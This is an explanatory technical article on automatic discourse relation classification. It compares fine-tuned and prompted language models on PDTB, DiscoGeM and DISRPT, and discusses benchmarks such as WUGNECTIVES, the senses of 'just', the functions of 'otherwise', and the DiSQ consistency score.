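Suppose that for Mary's story the annotator inserted "so" and chose Cause. If the model gives "so" a probability of 0.5, and gives Cause a probability of 0.8 once "so" is in place, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 = 0.91. If it gives "so" a probability of only 0.1 because it rates "and" as more likely, the loss rises to 2.30 + 0.22 = 2.52, even though the probability of Cause given "so" is still 0.8. Each example therefore trains the model to predict an ordinary English connective as well as the sense label.

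At test time, the model has only the two arguments and must supply its own connective. If it has always seen the annotator's connective in training, it may rely too heavily on its own when that is wrong. The design still seems to help. On PDTB 3.0 it scores 65.5% on the 14 senses, about two points more than a plain RoBERTa that Fan and colleagues trained. *On the Role of Context for Discourse Relation Classification in Scientific Writing* (2025), which applies the design to scientific papers, notes that it also suits explicit relations.

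### Using the label hierarchy

A plain classifier treats Contrast and Concession as no more alike than Contrast and Purpose. Costa and Kosseim built a model, HArch, that uses the PDTB hierarchy to link its decisions. It works in three steps:

1. A classifier predicts probabilities for the four broad senses.
2. A small network expands those four numbers into a vector as long as the encoder's, and the model mixes the two: α × (expanded Level 1 prediction) + (1 − α) × (encoder's vector). It learns the value of α in training.
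3. A second classifier uses the mixture to predict the 17 Level 2 senses, and a third does the same for Level 3 with help from both earlier predictions.

If the first step strongly favours Contingency, the second can give more weight to Cause, Purpose and Condition. The second step's input also includes the encoder's own vector, so a wrong broad prediction does not necessarily lead to a wrong specific one.

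On the English part of DiscoGeM 2.0, where the model predicts how readers' votes divide, the links made almost no difference at Level 1. They reduced the average distance between its predictions and the votes from 0.498 to 0.478 at Level 2 and from 0.569 to 0.541 at Level 3. HArch has about 125 million parameters, far fewer than a typical chatbot, but its predictions were closer to the votes than those of a prompted GPT-4o at all three levels.

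GOLF (Jiang, Zhang and Wang, 2023) instead uses the hierarchy in contrastive losses. It is among the best RoBERTa systems on the PDTB.

### Fine-tuned Llama against RoBERTa

Until recently, nearly all the leading systems for implicit relations used small encoders. Fan and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's poor results when prompted had discouraged researchers from training larger models. They fine-tuned the 8-billion and 70-billion parameter versions of Llama 3 using LoRA, which trains small extra matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Fine-tuning the larger model took about three and a half hours on one processor.

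They also tested whether it helps to point out how words in the two arguments are related. Some of these cues come from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations such as synonyms, opposites, and general and specific terms. In one pair of arguments, one profit figure "includes" some new businesses and another is calculated "excluding" them. WordNet lists the two verbs as opposites, which points to Contrast. Llama 3 70B then lists links that a dictionary would miss. In another pair, Arg1 defines tanks as vehicles of 25 tons or more, and Arg2 mentions Soviet tanks as light as 10 tons. Llama's list records a contrast between the two weights, and the correct sense is Concession.

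The table gives results on PDTB 3.0. The cues for RoBERTa were the written list only.

| System | Accuracy, 4 classes | Macro-F1, 4 classes | Accuracy, 14 classes | Macro-F1, 14 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72.9% | 68.0% | 63.2% | 52.4% |
| RoBERTa with cues | 74.3% | 69.4% | 64.3% | 53.7% |
| Liu and Strube (RoBERTa) | 76.2% | 71.2% | 65.5% | 54.9% |
| GOLF (RoBERTa) | 76.4% | 74.2% | 66.4% | 60.1% |
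| Llama 3 8B | 72.1% | 67.0% | 59.9% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3 8B with cues | 77.8% | 73.3% | 67.7% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.7% | 75.9% | 70.0% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3 70B with cues | 81.0% | 77.0% | 70.7% | 61.1% |

Without cues, Llama 3 70B was more accurate than every RoBERTa system, though GOLF had a slightly higher macro-F1 on the 14 classes. The 8B model did worse than a plain RoBERTa, which is far smaller, so size alone doesn't guarantee better results. An encoder that processes the whole input in both directions may suit the task better at that scale.

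Model size also explains an apparent conflict between papers. Wang and Wu fine-tuned an 8B Llama model on PDTB 2.0, got 70.4% on the four broad classes, and concluded that fine-tuned large models trail the best small ones. Their conclusion holds for the size they tested. Fan and colleagues got a similar 69.0% from their 8B model on the same corpus, but 75.1% from the 70B model.

### What the word cues add

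The cues helped the 8B model far more than the 70B model, raising accuracy on the 14 classes by 7.9 points and 0.8 points respectively. Fan and colleagues write that the 8B model with cues outperforms the plain 70B model, but on PDTB 3.0 this holds only for macro-F1 on the 14 classes. The plain 70B model is about two points more accurate with either set of classes.

The 8B model may have improved because it was getting answers from a stronger model. Llama 3 70B wrote the list for both models, and entries such as "Cause-Effect" nearly name the relation. Removing each kind of cue in turn helps to check this explanation.

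| Accuracy, 14 classes | No cues | WordNet only | Written list only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9% | 65.2% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 70.0% | 70.5% | 70.5% | 70.7% |

WordNet alone gave the 8B model about two thirds of its total gain. WordNet contains no judgement by the larger model about the text, so the 8B model benefited from information about how individual words relate. The choice of cues barely mattered for the 70B model, and its macro-F1 was slightly higher with either kind alone than with both.

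The 8B model improved on each of the six most common senses, most on Concession, where F1 rose from 48% to 64%. Removing the links between general and specific words lowered F1 on that sense by almost ten points. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because a concession often sets a particular case against a general expectation. This is plausible, but the test set has only about a hundred Concession items, so a handful of answers can change the score by several points.

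Of the Cause relations that the 8B model got right only with cues, 94% had a causal, contrastive or justifying link in the written list. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often such links appear in the lists for other relations, especially since the lists tend to include many kinds of link. The list for a pair about steel imports includes a cause, a contrast, a generalization, a justification and an elaboration, so the model still has to identify which of them matters.

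### DeDisCo and the DISRPT corpora

DeDisCo, the system by Ju and colleagues that won the DISRPT 2025 relation task, started from Qwen3-4B, which has 4.02 billion parameters. The competition allowed at most 4 billion, so the team removed the layer that changed its input least. They then trained all the remaining weights on examples written as prompts. Each prompt explains the task, lists the 17 classes, and gives the two arguments with their surrounding sentences, the direction of the relation, and details such as the language, the corpus and whether both arguments have the same speaker. The model outputs the name of one class.

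The team compared DeDisCo with an encoder of similar size, based on Google's multilingual mT5 model. DeDisCo averaged 71.3% over the 38 corpora, and the encoder averaged 64.3%. The encoder did better on only four corpora, three of them by about a point or less.

| Framework | Corpora | DeDisCo's mean accuracy | Lowest and highest corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse dependencies | 3 | 77.3% | 68.2%, 83.7% |
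| SDRT | 3 | 75.4% | 60.4%, 90.0% |
| ISO standard | 1 | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| PDTB | 14 | 73.1% | 59.2%, 96.7% |
| Extended RST | 2 | 70.3% | 67.1%, 73.5% |
| RST | 15 | 67.5% | 52.7%, 83.0% |

These means give every corpus equal weight. Li and Carenini report somewhat different framework scores for DeDisCo, such as 83.0% for SDRT, probably in part because large corpora count for more in their averages. In the four frameworks with at least three corpora, the spread between corpus scores is wider than any difference between the framework means, so a corpus's language, genre and share of explicit relations probably matter more than its framework.

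Ju and colleagues tested what DeDisCo relied on by removing one kind of information at a time. Direction mattered most, and without it accuracy fell by more than 4% on 32 of the 38 corpora and by more than 10% on 12 of them. Ordinary readers don't have this information, because it comes from the annotators' analysis. Removing the surrounding sentences typically lowered accuracy by about 3%, and by far more in a few corpora, including the Polish one.

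Removing the language, corpus and framework names from DeDisCo's input had little effect on its accuracy on many corpora, and sometimes improved it. This is only weak evidence that DeDisCo didn't learn separate patterns for each corpus, because it could often identify the corpus from the text. Instructions for building in Minecraft, for example, are easy to distinguish from a scientific abstract.

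### Training on explanations

Labels don't explain why a relation holds, so Wang and Wu used a large language model, Qwen-long, to generate explanations. They gave it every pair of arguments in their PDTB 2.0 data, including the test items, along with the correct label, and asked it to restate the arguments and explain the relation. This produced about 15,000 explanations, fewer than 100 of which needed correction or rewriting by hand.

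They then trained a small model to do two jobs. A RoBERTa encoder predicts the relation by filling in a connective, and a text generator attached to the same encoder writes the explanation. The total loss is a weighted sum:

L = α × (loss on the label) + β × (loss on the explanation)

Learning to write explanations is harder than learning to classify relations, so training began with more weight on explanation (α = 0.4, β = 0.6) and later shifted towards classification (α = 0.8, β = 0.2). Both tasks share the encoder, so learning to explain a relation can change the vectors that the model uses to classify it.

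Accuracy on the four broad classes rose from 71.8% to 73.1%, and macro-F1 from 66.9% to 68.0%. The accuracy gain amounts to about 14 more correct answers on a test set of 1,046 items, averaged over three training runs. In one item where the explanations helped, Arg1 is "It would have been too late to think about on Friday" and Arg2 is "We had to think about it ahead of time." The model trained without explanations labelled this a Comparison, possibly because "think about" appears in both arguments. The full model correctly labelled it Contingency.

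Human raters gave the model's explanations an average of 4.2 out of 5, but they saw only items with the right label. Even a good explanation of a correct answer may not reflect how the model reached it. Wang and Wu tested for a connection by deleting the words that mattered most for the explanation. This hurt classification more than deleting random words did, which shows that the two tasks depend on some of the same words, as expected when they share an encoder. When the model had to write its explanation before choosing a label, its accuracy dropped significantly. The explanations seem useful as extra training material, but there is little sign that the model uses them to reach its answer.

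### Synthetic examples

Labelled data is expensive, so several teams have used language models to generate it. They usually give a model a sentence and a relation and have it write a second sentence that has that relation to the first. In a 2024 study by Omura, Cheng and Kurohashi, adding such examples to the PDTB's training data raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 64.2% to 64.8% and its macro-F1 from 57.1% to 59.5%.

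Yung, Suresh and colleagues used the method to try to adapt a PDTB-trained RoBERTa to the genres in DiscoGeM. They took real sentences from parliamentary speeches, Wikipedia and novels, and had three language models continue them. They then checked the results with the PDTB-trained model and, in the strictest setting, kept an example only if the model predicted the intended relation. None of the versions they tested was consistently better than the original model. Most differences, of up to 2.7 points, were within the normal variation between training runs. With a looser filter, accuracy on the speeches fell from 42% to 22%.

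A strict filter keeps mainly examples that the model can already classify, so it learns little from them, while a loose filter lets in wrong labels. The researchers also found that the valid examples were often too typical of their relation. A language model asked for a cause tends to write an obvious one, whereas relations in real text are often indirect or ambiguous.

Synthetic data may be more useful in a language with no labelled data at all. Mahmood, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Data Scarcity for Low-Resource Discourse Classification*, generated Urdu examples with four language models, showing them English PDTB examples of each relation. They tested five multilingual encoders on 2,763 items from Urdu newspapers and Wikipedia. The most accurate of the five was XLM-RoBERTa:

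| Training data | Examples | Accuracy on Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the most common label) | 0 | 28.8% |
| English PDTB 3.0 | about 14,000 | 42.9% |
| Synthetic Urdu | 6,421 | 42.0% |
| Synthetic Urdu | 69,395 | 44.2% |
| Urdu labels checked by people | 6,421 | 68.2% |

Nearly eleven times as much synthetic data raised the score by only about two points, and the result was barely better than training on English. For the other four encoders, synthetic data beat English by more, between 4 and 14 points. But training on the same number of real Urdu examples, with labels that people had checked, gave a score 24 points higher than training on the full synthetic set.

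That gap probably overstates the value of human labels. The real training and test items came from the same process. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 labelled each item, and only those on which they agreed went to human reviewers. A model trained on such items therefore learns the characteristics of the test items as well as the meanings of the relations. Even so, Mahmood and colleagues show that training on tens of thousands of clear examples of a relation is a poor substitute for training on real text labelled by people.

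### How much carries over to new genres

If a model has learned to infer relations, it should still do well when the texts and the annotators change. The table compares Llama 3's accuracy on the PDTB and on DiscoGeM. Fan and colleagues trained every version only on PDTB 3.0.

| Test texts | 8B | 8B with cues | 70B | 70B with cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDTB 3.0 news | 59.9% | 67.7% | 70.0% | 70.7% |
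| Parliamentary speeches | 46.6% | 50.8% | 52.6% | 55.7% |
| Novels | 43.7% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 52.1% |
| Wikipedia | 49.6% | 60.3% | 55.4% | 62.0% |

All four versions lose accuracy outside the news. But the cues help the 70B model more on unfamiliar texts, where they add 2.5 to 6.6 points, than on the PDTB. This may be because "include" and "exclude" are related in the same way in a novel as in a newspaper, while the habits of PDTB annotators don't carry over to other texts. The Wikipedia gain is the least certain, because the percentages suggest a test set of only 121 items, on which 6.6 points is eight answers.

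Some of the gains on the four broad classes are misleading. On Wikipedia, the plain 8B model scored 38.2% and the version with cues scored 71.8%. But the plain model's macro-F1 was 13.1%, roughly what it would get by giving every item the same label. It had apparently stopped distinguishing the classes, so most of the 34-point difference reflects an unusually bad baseline.

RoBERTa's score drops more than Llama 3 70B's between the PDTB and DiscoGeM. In tests by Yung, Suresh and colleagues, a RoBERTa trained on the PDTB scored between 42% and 46% on the three DiscoGeM genres, about 20 points below its usual PDTB score. They also tested GOLF, which scores about three points higher than a plain RoBERTa on the PDTB, and found no significant advantage on DiscoGeM. The gains from GOLF's more elaborate training seem to be specific to the PDTB.

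### Why trained models lead

On the PDTB-style version of the GUM corpus, DeDisCo scored 71.4%, while Li and Carenini got 44.2% by prompting Qwen3-32B, a model of the same family that is eight times the size of the one behind DeDisCo and had not been trained on this kind of data. The larger model surely understands English at least as well, so training cannot have made DeDisCo's model a much better reader. It could instead have taught DeDisCo the annotators' conventions, shortcuts based on particular words, or a better way of using what it already knew.

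The labelling conventions probably account for a large part of the trained model's lead. Training helped most with Concession and Level-of-detail, the two senses whose boundaries are hard to guess from their names. Llama 3 8B is weaker than GPT-4 in most respects, but after training it reached an F1 of 0.48 on Concession and 0.52 on Level-of-detail, while GPT-4 scored 0.02 and 0.18 with a multiple-choice prompt. Llama's lead on Cause and Instantiation was at most about half as large.

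The trained model's lead also seems to shrink by more than half when the annotators change. On the PDTB's 14 classes, a trained RoBERTa beats the prompted GPT-4 by about 26 points. On DiscoGeM, which GPT-4 labelled with 33% accuracy, the PDTB-trained RoBERTa leads by only about 9 to 13 points. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4 chose from seven senses and the two studies used different items and scoring.

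DeDisCo's results suggest that unfamiliar genres explain at most part of the loss. The system was tested on GENTLE, a collection of varied genres modelled on GUM, without being trained on any GENTLE texts. Ju and colleagues report accuracies 3 to 6 points lower on GENTLE than on GUM. Accuracy fell further, by 12 points, between the PDTB and English TED talks labelled in a similar way. Both drops are smaller than the 15 to 20 points that Llama 3 70B lost between the PDTB and DiscoGeM, which differ in both genre and annotation method. However, the DISRPT corpora also include explicit relations, which may have made DeDisCo's drops smaller, since a connective such as "because" is equally easy to recognize in any genre.

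The evidence on shortcuts is less clear. Trained models sometimes seem to follow a single misleading word. In one of Wang and Wu's examples, a stock market rally pauses and resumes, and then the market closes. The model trained without explanations answered Comparison rather than Temporal, perhaps because Arg1 begins with "Instead". The results with WordNet show that relations between words can considerably improve a small model's accuracy. The 70B model may gain little from these cues because it understands the whole passage, or because it had already learned to use the same word pairs without help, so the results don't show that it is free of such shortcuts.

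The comparison between trained models is the best evidence that training can also draw on better inference. Llama 3 70B and RoBERTa were trained on the same PDTB labels, so knowledge of the conventions should not give either a large advantage. The 70B model leads by about 7 points on the PDTB and by roughly 6 to 11 on the three DiscoGeM genres, whereas GOLF's smaller lead over RoBERTa disappeared on DiscoGeM. Because the 70B model's lead holds across a change of genre and annotators, it is more likely to come from what the model had learned about language and the world before it was trained on discourse labels.

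## What models infer from connectives

When a connective marks a relation, a program can usually name the relation without reading the arguments. *Using Syntax to Disambiguate Explicit Discourse Connectives in Text* (Pitler and Nenkova, 2009) separated two decisions the program has to make. It first has to decide whether a word is acting as a connective, since "once" can join two clauses or mean "formerly". It then has to choose a sense if the connective is ambiguous, as "since" is. Information about the sentence's grammar improved both decisions, and the program chose senses about as well as people did.

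Later papers give different accuracies for the version that used only the connective. Fan and colleagues report 85.8% on the four broad senses, while *What Causes the Failure of Explicit to Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition?* (Liu, Wan and Strube, 2024) reports over 90%. The lower figure may be the accuracy of deciding whether a word is a connective. Either way, a program can score very well by labelling every "because" Contingency and every "but" Comparison. ChatGPT's 86% on explicit relations, with examples in the prompt, is therefore weak evidence that it understood the arguments.

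### Why deleting the connective makes poor training data

Because connectives are reliable clues, researchers hoped to use them to label training data automatically. A program can find "Mary could not enter her office because she had lost her keys", record the relation as Cause, delete "because", and add the two remaining clauses to a training set for implicit relations. Examples made this way take almost no human effort, whereas people have to read and judge every genuine implicit relation.

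Models trained like this did well on test examples produced in the same way. But the method worked badly when Sporleder and Lascarides (2008), in *Using automatically labelled examples to classify rhetorical relations*, tried it on relations that had no connective to begin with. They suspected that the two kinds of text differ linguistically, although they had examined only a few examples.

Liu, Wan and Strube identified a more specific cause, which they call label shift. Deleting a connective can change the relation. In "Max fell. Then John pushed him," the push comes after the fall, but without "then" it seems to have caused the fall. A program that deletes "then" but keeps the label Temporal teaches the model to misread the passage. In one of their examples from the PDTB, a bank's share price collapses and "then" its managers recommend suspending the dividend. Without "then", the suspension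 looks like the reason for the collapse.

To find out how common this is, they removed the connectives from 100 explicit relations and had two trained students label the results. The new label differed from the original in 37 cases. Some passages expressed a different relation, some fitted two relations equally well, and some had no apparent relation. Some of these differences probably reflect ordinary disagreement between annotators, since the experts in Hoek and colleagues' study disagreed on 34% of relations that never had a connective. But the two students agreed well with each other (kappa 0.73), so many of the new labels were not just noise.

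They also compared explicit and implicit relations by training RoBERTa on the arguments alone, then testing it on each example with and without its connective. For the implicit relations, they used the connective that annotators had inserted. Adding the connective changed the predicted relation for about 30% of the explicit examples but only about 5% of the implicit ones. This fits the idea that writers tend to leave out connectives that readers don't need, though the evidence is indirect because RoBERTa's predictions may not change in the same cases as a reader's inferences.

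The type of connective mattered most, and whether it was ambiguous mattered much less. Deleting an adverb such as "however" usually leaves two complete sentences, but deleting a conjunction can leave an ungrammatical one, such as "Mary could not enter her office she had lost her keys".

The table shows how RoBERTa did on the implicit relations in PDTB 3.0 after different kinds of training.

| Training data | Accuracy, Level 1 | Macro-F1, Level 1 | Accuracy, Level 2 | Macro-F1, Level 2 |
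|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the most common label) | 43.6% | 15.2% | 27.7% | 3.1% |
| Explicit relations, connectives deleted | 51.5% | 45.3% | 39.1% | 33.6% |
| The same, with two remedies | 57.5% | 51.0% | 41.5% | 37.1% |
| Genuine implicit relations | 72.4% | 67.2% | 62.6% | 53.1% |

The first remedy was to drop the examples whose RoBERTa vectors changed most when the connective was deleted. The second was to train the model to restore a connective before choosing a relation. Together they closed about a quarter of the gap in macro-F1 at Level 1, and about half on PDTB 2.0. Label shift is therefore a cause of the problem, but probably not the only one.

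A shortage of data does not explain the remaining gap. With equal numbers of training examples, RoBERTa reached 69.9% at Level 1 after training on implicit relations, 52.3% on the explicit relations kept by the first remedy, and 48.6% on a random sample of explicit ones. Liu, Wan and Strube suggest that differences in grammar and in the mix of relations account for some of this gap. On the GUM corpus, training on explicit relations gave 37.8% accuracy, barely above the 35.8% from always choosing the most common label and far below the 62.1% from training on implicit relations.

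### What follows from a connective

A test that asks what follows from a connective needs no labels, so it separates knowing what "although" means from knowing an annotation scheme.

In one item from WUGNECTIVES, the invented-word benchmark by Brubaker and colleagues, Lucy says, "Even though I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer feps to geks." The model has to say whether feps are leafy vegetables. Someone who hates leafy vegetables would normally avoid them, and "even though" signals that Lucy's preference goes against that expectation, so feps must be leafy vegetables. If she had said "because", her dislike would explain her preference, and the answer would be no.

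The answer also reverses if "hate" becomes "love":

| Lucy prefers feps to geks... | ...and loves leafy vegetables | ...and hates leafy vegetables |
|---|---|---|
| "Because" | Feps are leafy vegetables | Feps are not leafy vegetables |
| "Although" or "even though" | Feps are not leafy vegetables | Feps are leafy vegetables |

The model therefore has to combine the connective with the verb.

The benchmark covers 41 connectives and has 740 such sentences, each with 12 versions of the question. In some items, a speaker finds "feps such as blickets" awful, which implies that blickets are feps. In others, the model must say which of two invented festivals, such as Wugfest and Daxday, started first. Every item has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

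Brubaker and colleagues tested 17 models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. One, a version of Qwen2.5 14B, was trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning to reason step by step.

| Sense | Typical connectives | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | "because", "therefore" | 13 of the 17 models were at least 5 points above chance on both reasons and results, but only the reasoning model exceeded 75% on both |
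| Concession | "although", "despite that" | All the models were at about chance |
| Instantiation | "for example", "such as" | Most models were at about chance; Qwen2.5 models of 7 billion parameters or more did better, and the reasoning model scored 82% |
| Order in time | "before", "once" | Very uneven, with the reasoning model and some larger instruction-tuned models more consistent |

Scores on temporal order are hard to interpret because a program can often get the right answer by always picking the event mentioned first. This shortcut is right 92.5% of the time when the connective indicates that the event in Arg1 happened first, as "before" does, and 56.4% of the time when it indicates that the event in Arg2 happened first. A high score on the first kind of item is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the connective.

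A different shortcut could explain part of the contrast between cause and concession. Suppose a model ignores the connective and answers yes after "love" and no after "hate". It would get both of the "because" cases about Lucy right and both of the "although" cases wrong. The models can't have followed this rule throughout, or their scores on concession would have been close to zero. But those scores often fell below 50% when "although" or "even though" opened the sentence, as the rule predicts. The models may therefore have got some of the "because" cases right by relying more on the verb than on the connective.

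Larger models did no better overall, and neither did models trained to follow instructions. How often a connective appears in web text didn't predict the scores either. The reasoning model beat the two other versions of Qwen2.5 14B on every sense except concession. It could write out its reasoning before answering, while the researchers took the other models' answers from the probabilities of the possible replies. Its advantage may come from writing out its reasoning rather than from better knowledge of connectives.

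Brubaker and colleagues then replaced the invented words with real ones, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale." Scores rose, and larger models now did better than smaller ones, perhaps because they could answer from the fact that mangos are fruits, without using the connective. Scores on concession rose least, and models with fewer than 8 billion parameters had particular trouble with it, even though world knowledge was enough to answer.

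Brubaker and colleagues relate the models' weakness on concession to studies of brain responses during reading, which found concessive connectives harder to process than causal ones. The comparison is loose, because a sentence can take more effort to process and still be understood, and nobody gave the WUGNECTIVES items to people. A human score would be especially useful because some of the expected answers are open to doubt. The researchers give the example of someone who loves tall buildings but prefers Austin to New York. Austin could still have tall buildings, just fewer of them. They chose properties that seem to be all or nothing, such as being an island, but acknowledge that it is debatable whether any property truly is.

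All 17 models were also small by current standards, so the results don't show that the largest models have the same difficulty with concession. Every item contains a connective, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can infer why Mary could not enter her office when no connective links the two sentences about her.

### Several meanings of "just"

"Although" nearly always signals some kind of opposition, but other words have very different functions in different sentences. "Just" is a discourse particle, a word that comments on the context or on the speaker's attitude. It does not join two arguments as a connective does, but it raises a similar question about whether a model understands small words that depend on context. Sheffield, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Is It JUST Semantics?*, tested six of its senses:

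| Sense | Example | Meaning of "just" |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | "Betsy just eats chicken nuggets." | She eats nothing else |
| Unelaboratory | "Fido is just a dog." | There is no more to add, such as a breed |
| Unexplanatory | "The lights in this place just turn on and off." | There is no known explanation |
| Emphatic | "This pumpkin bisque is just delicious!" | It strengthens "delicious" |
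| Temporal | "My brother just flew in to town." | Recently |
| Adjective | "She was a just and fair sovereign." | Fair |

An expert wrote 90 sentences, 15 for each of the six senses, so that each sentence had only one reading. Linguists also labelled 149 sentences from film subtitles. Sheffield and colleagues gave ten open-weight models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, definitions and examples of all six senses. They checked which label each model gave the highest probability, and reported accuracy on the first four senses.

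On the constructed sentences, every model except the smallest did far better than guessing. On the subtitles, accuracy fell by an average of 24 points, and even the largest model did no better than always answering "Exclusive", which would be right for 40% of the sentences. Adding the two previous lines of dialogue lowered accuracy by another 5 points on average. Real dialogue is more ambiguous than sentences written for a test, but the annotators had agreed on a main reading for these examples, so a good reader should be able to find it.

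Since the labels come from linguistic theory, Sheffield and colleagues also ran a test without them. They gave the models pairs of constructed sentences and asked whether "just" had the same use in both. To check the method, they ran the same test with "bat" and "bank", whose meanings the models clearly separated.

All but the smallest model were more likely to answer yes when the two uses of "just" matched. They mainly separated the adjective and, to a lesser extent, the temporal sense from the rest. Five models also distinguished the unelaboratory and emphatic senses, but none clearly separated all four of the subtler ones. Unfamiliar labels therefore can't fully explain the models' difficulty. However, the question doesn't specify how similar two uses must be to count as the same. In both Fido being "just a dog" and Betsy eating "just" nuggets, the word rules something out, so a reasonable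 person could call them the same use.

Li and Carenini included both sets of sentences in BeDiscovER. Given definitions and examples, GPT-5-mini at high effort scored 63.4% on the subtitles, well above the 40% baseline, and 65.6% on the constructed sentences. It almost never recognized the unelaboratory and unexplanatory senses, which make up a third of the constructed sentences, so it must have got nearly all the other constructed sentences right.

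The prompt may have made those two senses harder to separate. Its example of the unelaboratory sense, "I just don't like it", could equally mean that the speaker has no explanation for the dislike.

### Four functions of "otherwise"

"Otherwise" does join two arguments, and what it means depends on both of them. After "Take your umbrella", it can introduce the result of not taking one ("you'll get wet") or another option ("bring a raincoat"). Liu, Webber and Rohde (2025), in *Otherwise in Context*, collected 294 passages from British and American texts and sorted them into four functions:

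| Function | Example |
|---|---|
| Consequence | "I like you too. Otherwise, we wouldn't be friends." |
| Argumentation | "We have to operate immediately. Otherwise, she will die." |
| Enumeration | "I like a nice curry. Otherwise, I'll nibble on fruit." |
| Exception | "Some people are riding horses. Otherwise, people are traveling on foot." |

Argumentation is a special case of Consequence in which the outcome is bad and following the advice could prevent it. Annotators found the functions easy to recognize. They paraphrased "otherwise" instead of choosing a technical label. Several annotators read the same fifth of the passages, and their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.87.

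Liu, Webber and Rohde tested models without using labels at all. They replaced "otherwise" with phrases that fit only one function, such as "because otherwise" for Consequence and "alternatively" for Enumeration. They then measured how well each phrase helped the model predict the words that followed, using surprisal:

surprisal of a word = −log p(word | all the words before it)

Suppose a model gives each word of "you'll get wet" a probability of 0.25 after "Take your umbrella. Because otherwise," and 0.1 after "Take your umbrella. Alternatively,". With natural logarithms, the average surprisal is 1.39 after "Because otherwise" and 2.30 after "Alternatively". The first is lower, so the model's reading counts as Consequence.

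By this method, GPT-2 scored 51%, GPT-Neo 56% and Mistral 7B 59%. The researchers accepted Consequence phrases as correct for Argumentation passages, so a program that always chose a Consequence phrase would score a little over 60%. The 45% from always answering "Argumentation" is therefore too low a baseline. If Consequence phrases had not been accepted for those passages, the breakdown by function implies that all three models would have scored between about 41% and 45%.

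The models were still sensitive to the function. Mistral preferred an Exception phrase in 48% of the Exception passages but only 7% of the Argumentation ones. Some of this sensitivity may come from individual words, since "must" and "should" in the first argument often go with Argumentation, and "can" and "could" with Enumeration. When the researchers counted only a few of the words up to the main verb of the second argument, GPT-Neo's score rose from 56% to 64%.

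Li and Carenini used the same passages but asked models to choose one of the four labels. They varied how much the prompt explained, which helps show how much of a low score comes from unfamiliar labels.

| Model | Labels only | With definitions | With definitions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 35.5% | 43.9% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 34.6% | 36.8% | 51.9% |
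| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 34.3% | 49.3% | 66.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.2% | 38.9% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.0% | 21.4% | 30.6% |

Given only the labels, every model in the table scored lower than a program that always answers "Argumentation". Adding explanations doubled GPT-5-mini's score at high effort, although the passages and the four options stayed the same. Its score with only the labels must therefore have greatly understated how well it understood "otherwise". Few people would think to call the relation "Argumentation" after reading that a patient will die without an operation.

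Definitions alone added only about 8 points, perhaps because every Argumentation passage also fits the definition of Consequence. One example of each function added another 28 points, probably by showing how to distinguish them.

More reasoning also helped far more when the prompt explained the labels. Raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort added less than one point when the prompt gave only the labels, 7 points when it added definitions, and 20 when it also included examples. This supports the idea that longer reasoning helped little on the DISRPT classes because the prompt did not define them.

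Even with full explanations, GPT-5-mini chose Consequence too often and had trouble recognizing Enumeration. A clearer prompt might have helped. The prompt's example of Exception was "He is usually very punctual. Otherwise, he would have arrived on time," which makes little sense and does not match the definition beside it.

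## Checking whether a model's answers are consistent

Miao and colleagues introduced Discursive Socratic Questioning (DiSQ) in 2024. It asks a model a dozen or more true-or-false questions about the same relation in a passage, rather than a single multiple-choice question.

### Three kinds of question

The prompt gives the model the two arguments but not the label. In the example about changing prices, Arg1 complains that sellers "keep changing their prices" and Arg2 is "It's very frustrating". The PDTB label is Result. Each question concerns one event from each argument:

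- **Targeted question:** are the price changes a reason for the frustration? The right answer is "true".
- **Counterfactual question:** do the price changes contrast with the frustration? This relation doesn't fit the label, so the right answer is "false".
- **Converse question:** is the frustration the result of the price changes? This restates the targeted question from the other side, so it should get the same answer.

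The model in the example answers "true", "true" and "false", so only its first answer is right.

A full set has twelve questions, made up of one targeted question, five counterfactual questions and the converse of each of these six. For a symmetrical relation such as contrast, the converse only swaps the two events. For other relations, the wording also changes, so "A happens before B" becomes "B happens after A".

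### Multiplying three rates

The DiSQ score is a product:

DiSQ = T × C × K

T is the share of targeted questions and their converses that the model answers "true". C is the share of counterfactual questions and their converses that it answers "false". K is the share of questions that get the same answer as their converse.

Suppose the model in the example accepts the contrast in both directions and gets the other eight counterfactual answers right. T is 1/2 because the model accepted the reason but not the result. C is 8/10. K is 5/6 because only the reason and result answers conflict. The score is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.83 = 0.33. If the model had also accepted the result, T and K would both be 1 and the score would be 0.80. Rejecting the result lowers the score by more than half because it reduces both T and K. Accepting the contrast in both directions lowers the score less because the two wrong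 answers are consistent with each other, so they reduce only C.

A model that answers at random gets half of the targeted questions and half of the counterfactual ones right. Two random answers also match half the time, so its score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

Miao and colleagues chose a product to reward balance among the three rates. Rates of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 have the same sum as 0.9, 0.9 and 0, but their product is 0.216 instead of zero. A stronger reason to use a product is that it gives zero to a program that answers "true" to everything. Such a program is perfectly consistent and gets every targeted question right, so the average of its three rates would be 0.67.

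The product makes respectable results look poor, since 75% on all three rates gives only 0.42. A score of 0.125 is also easy to beat. A program that tossed a coin for each question and repeated the answer for the converse would score 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 without reading the passage.

### Choosing the events

An argument often contains several events, and only some of them are involved in the relation. Arg1 in the example also includes "I want to buy", which doesn't cause the frustration. Miao and colleagues extracted candidate events automatically and had LLaMA2-13B pick the pairs that express the relation. They gave the model the correct label and, for each relation, one good and one bad example. They used a model because annotating by hand is slow and hard to extend to other tasks.

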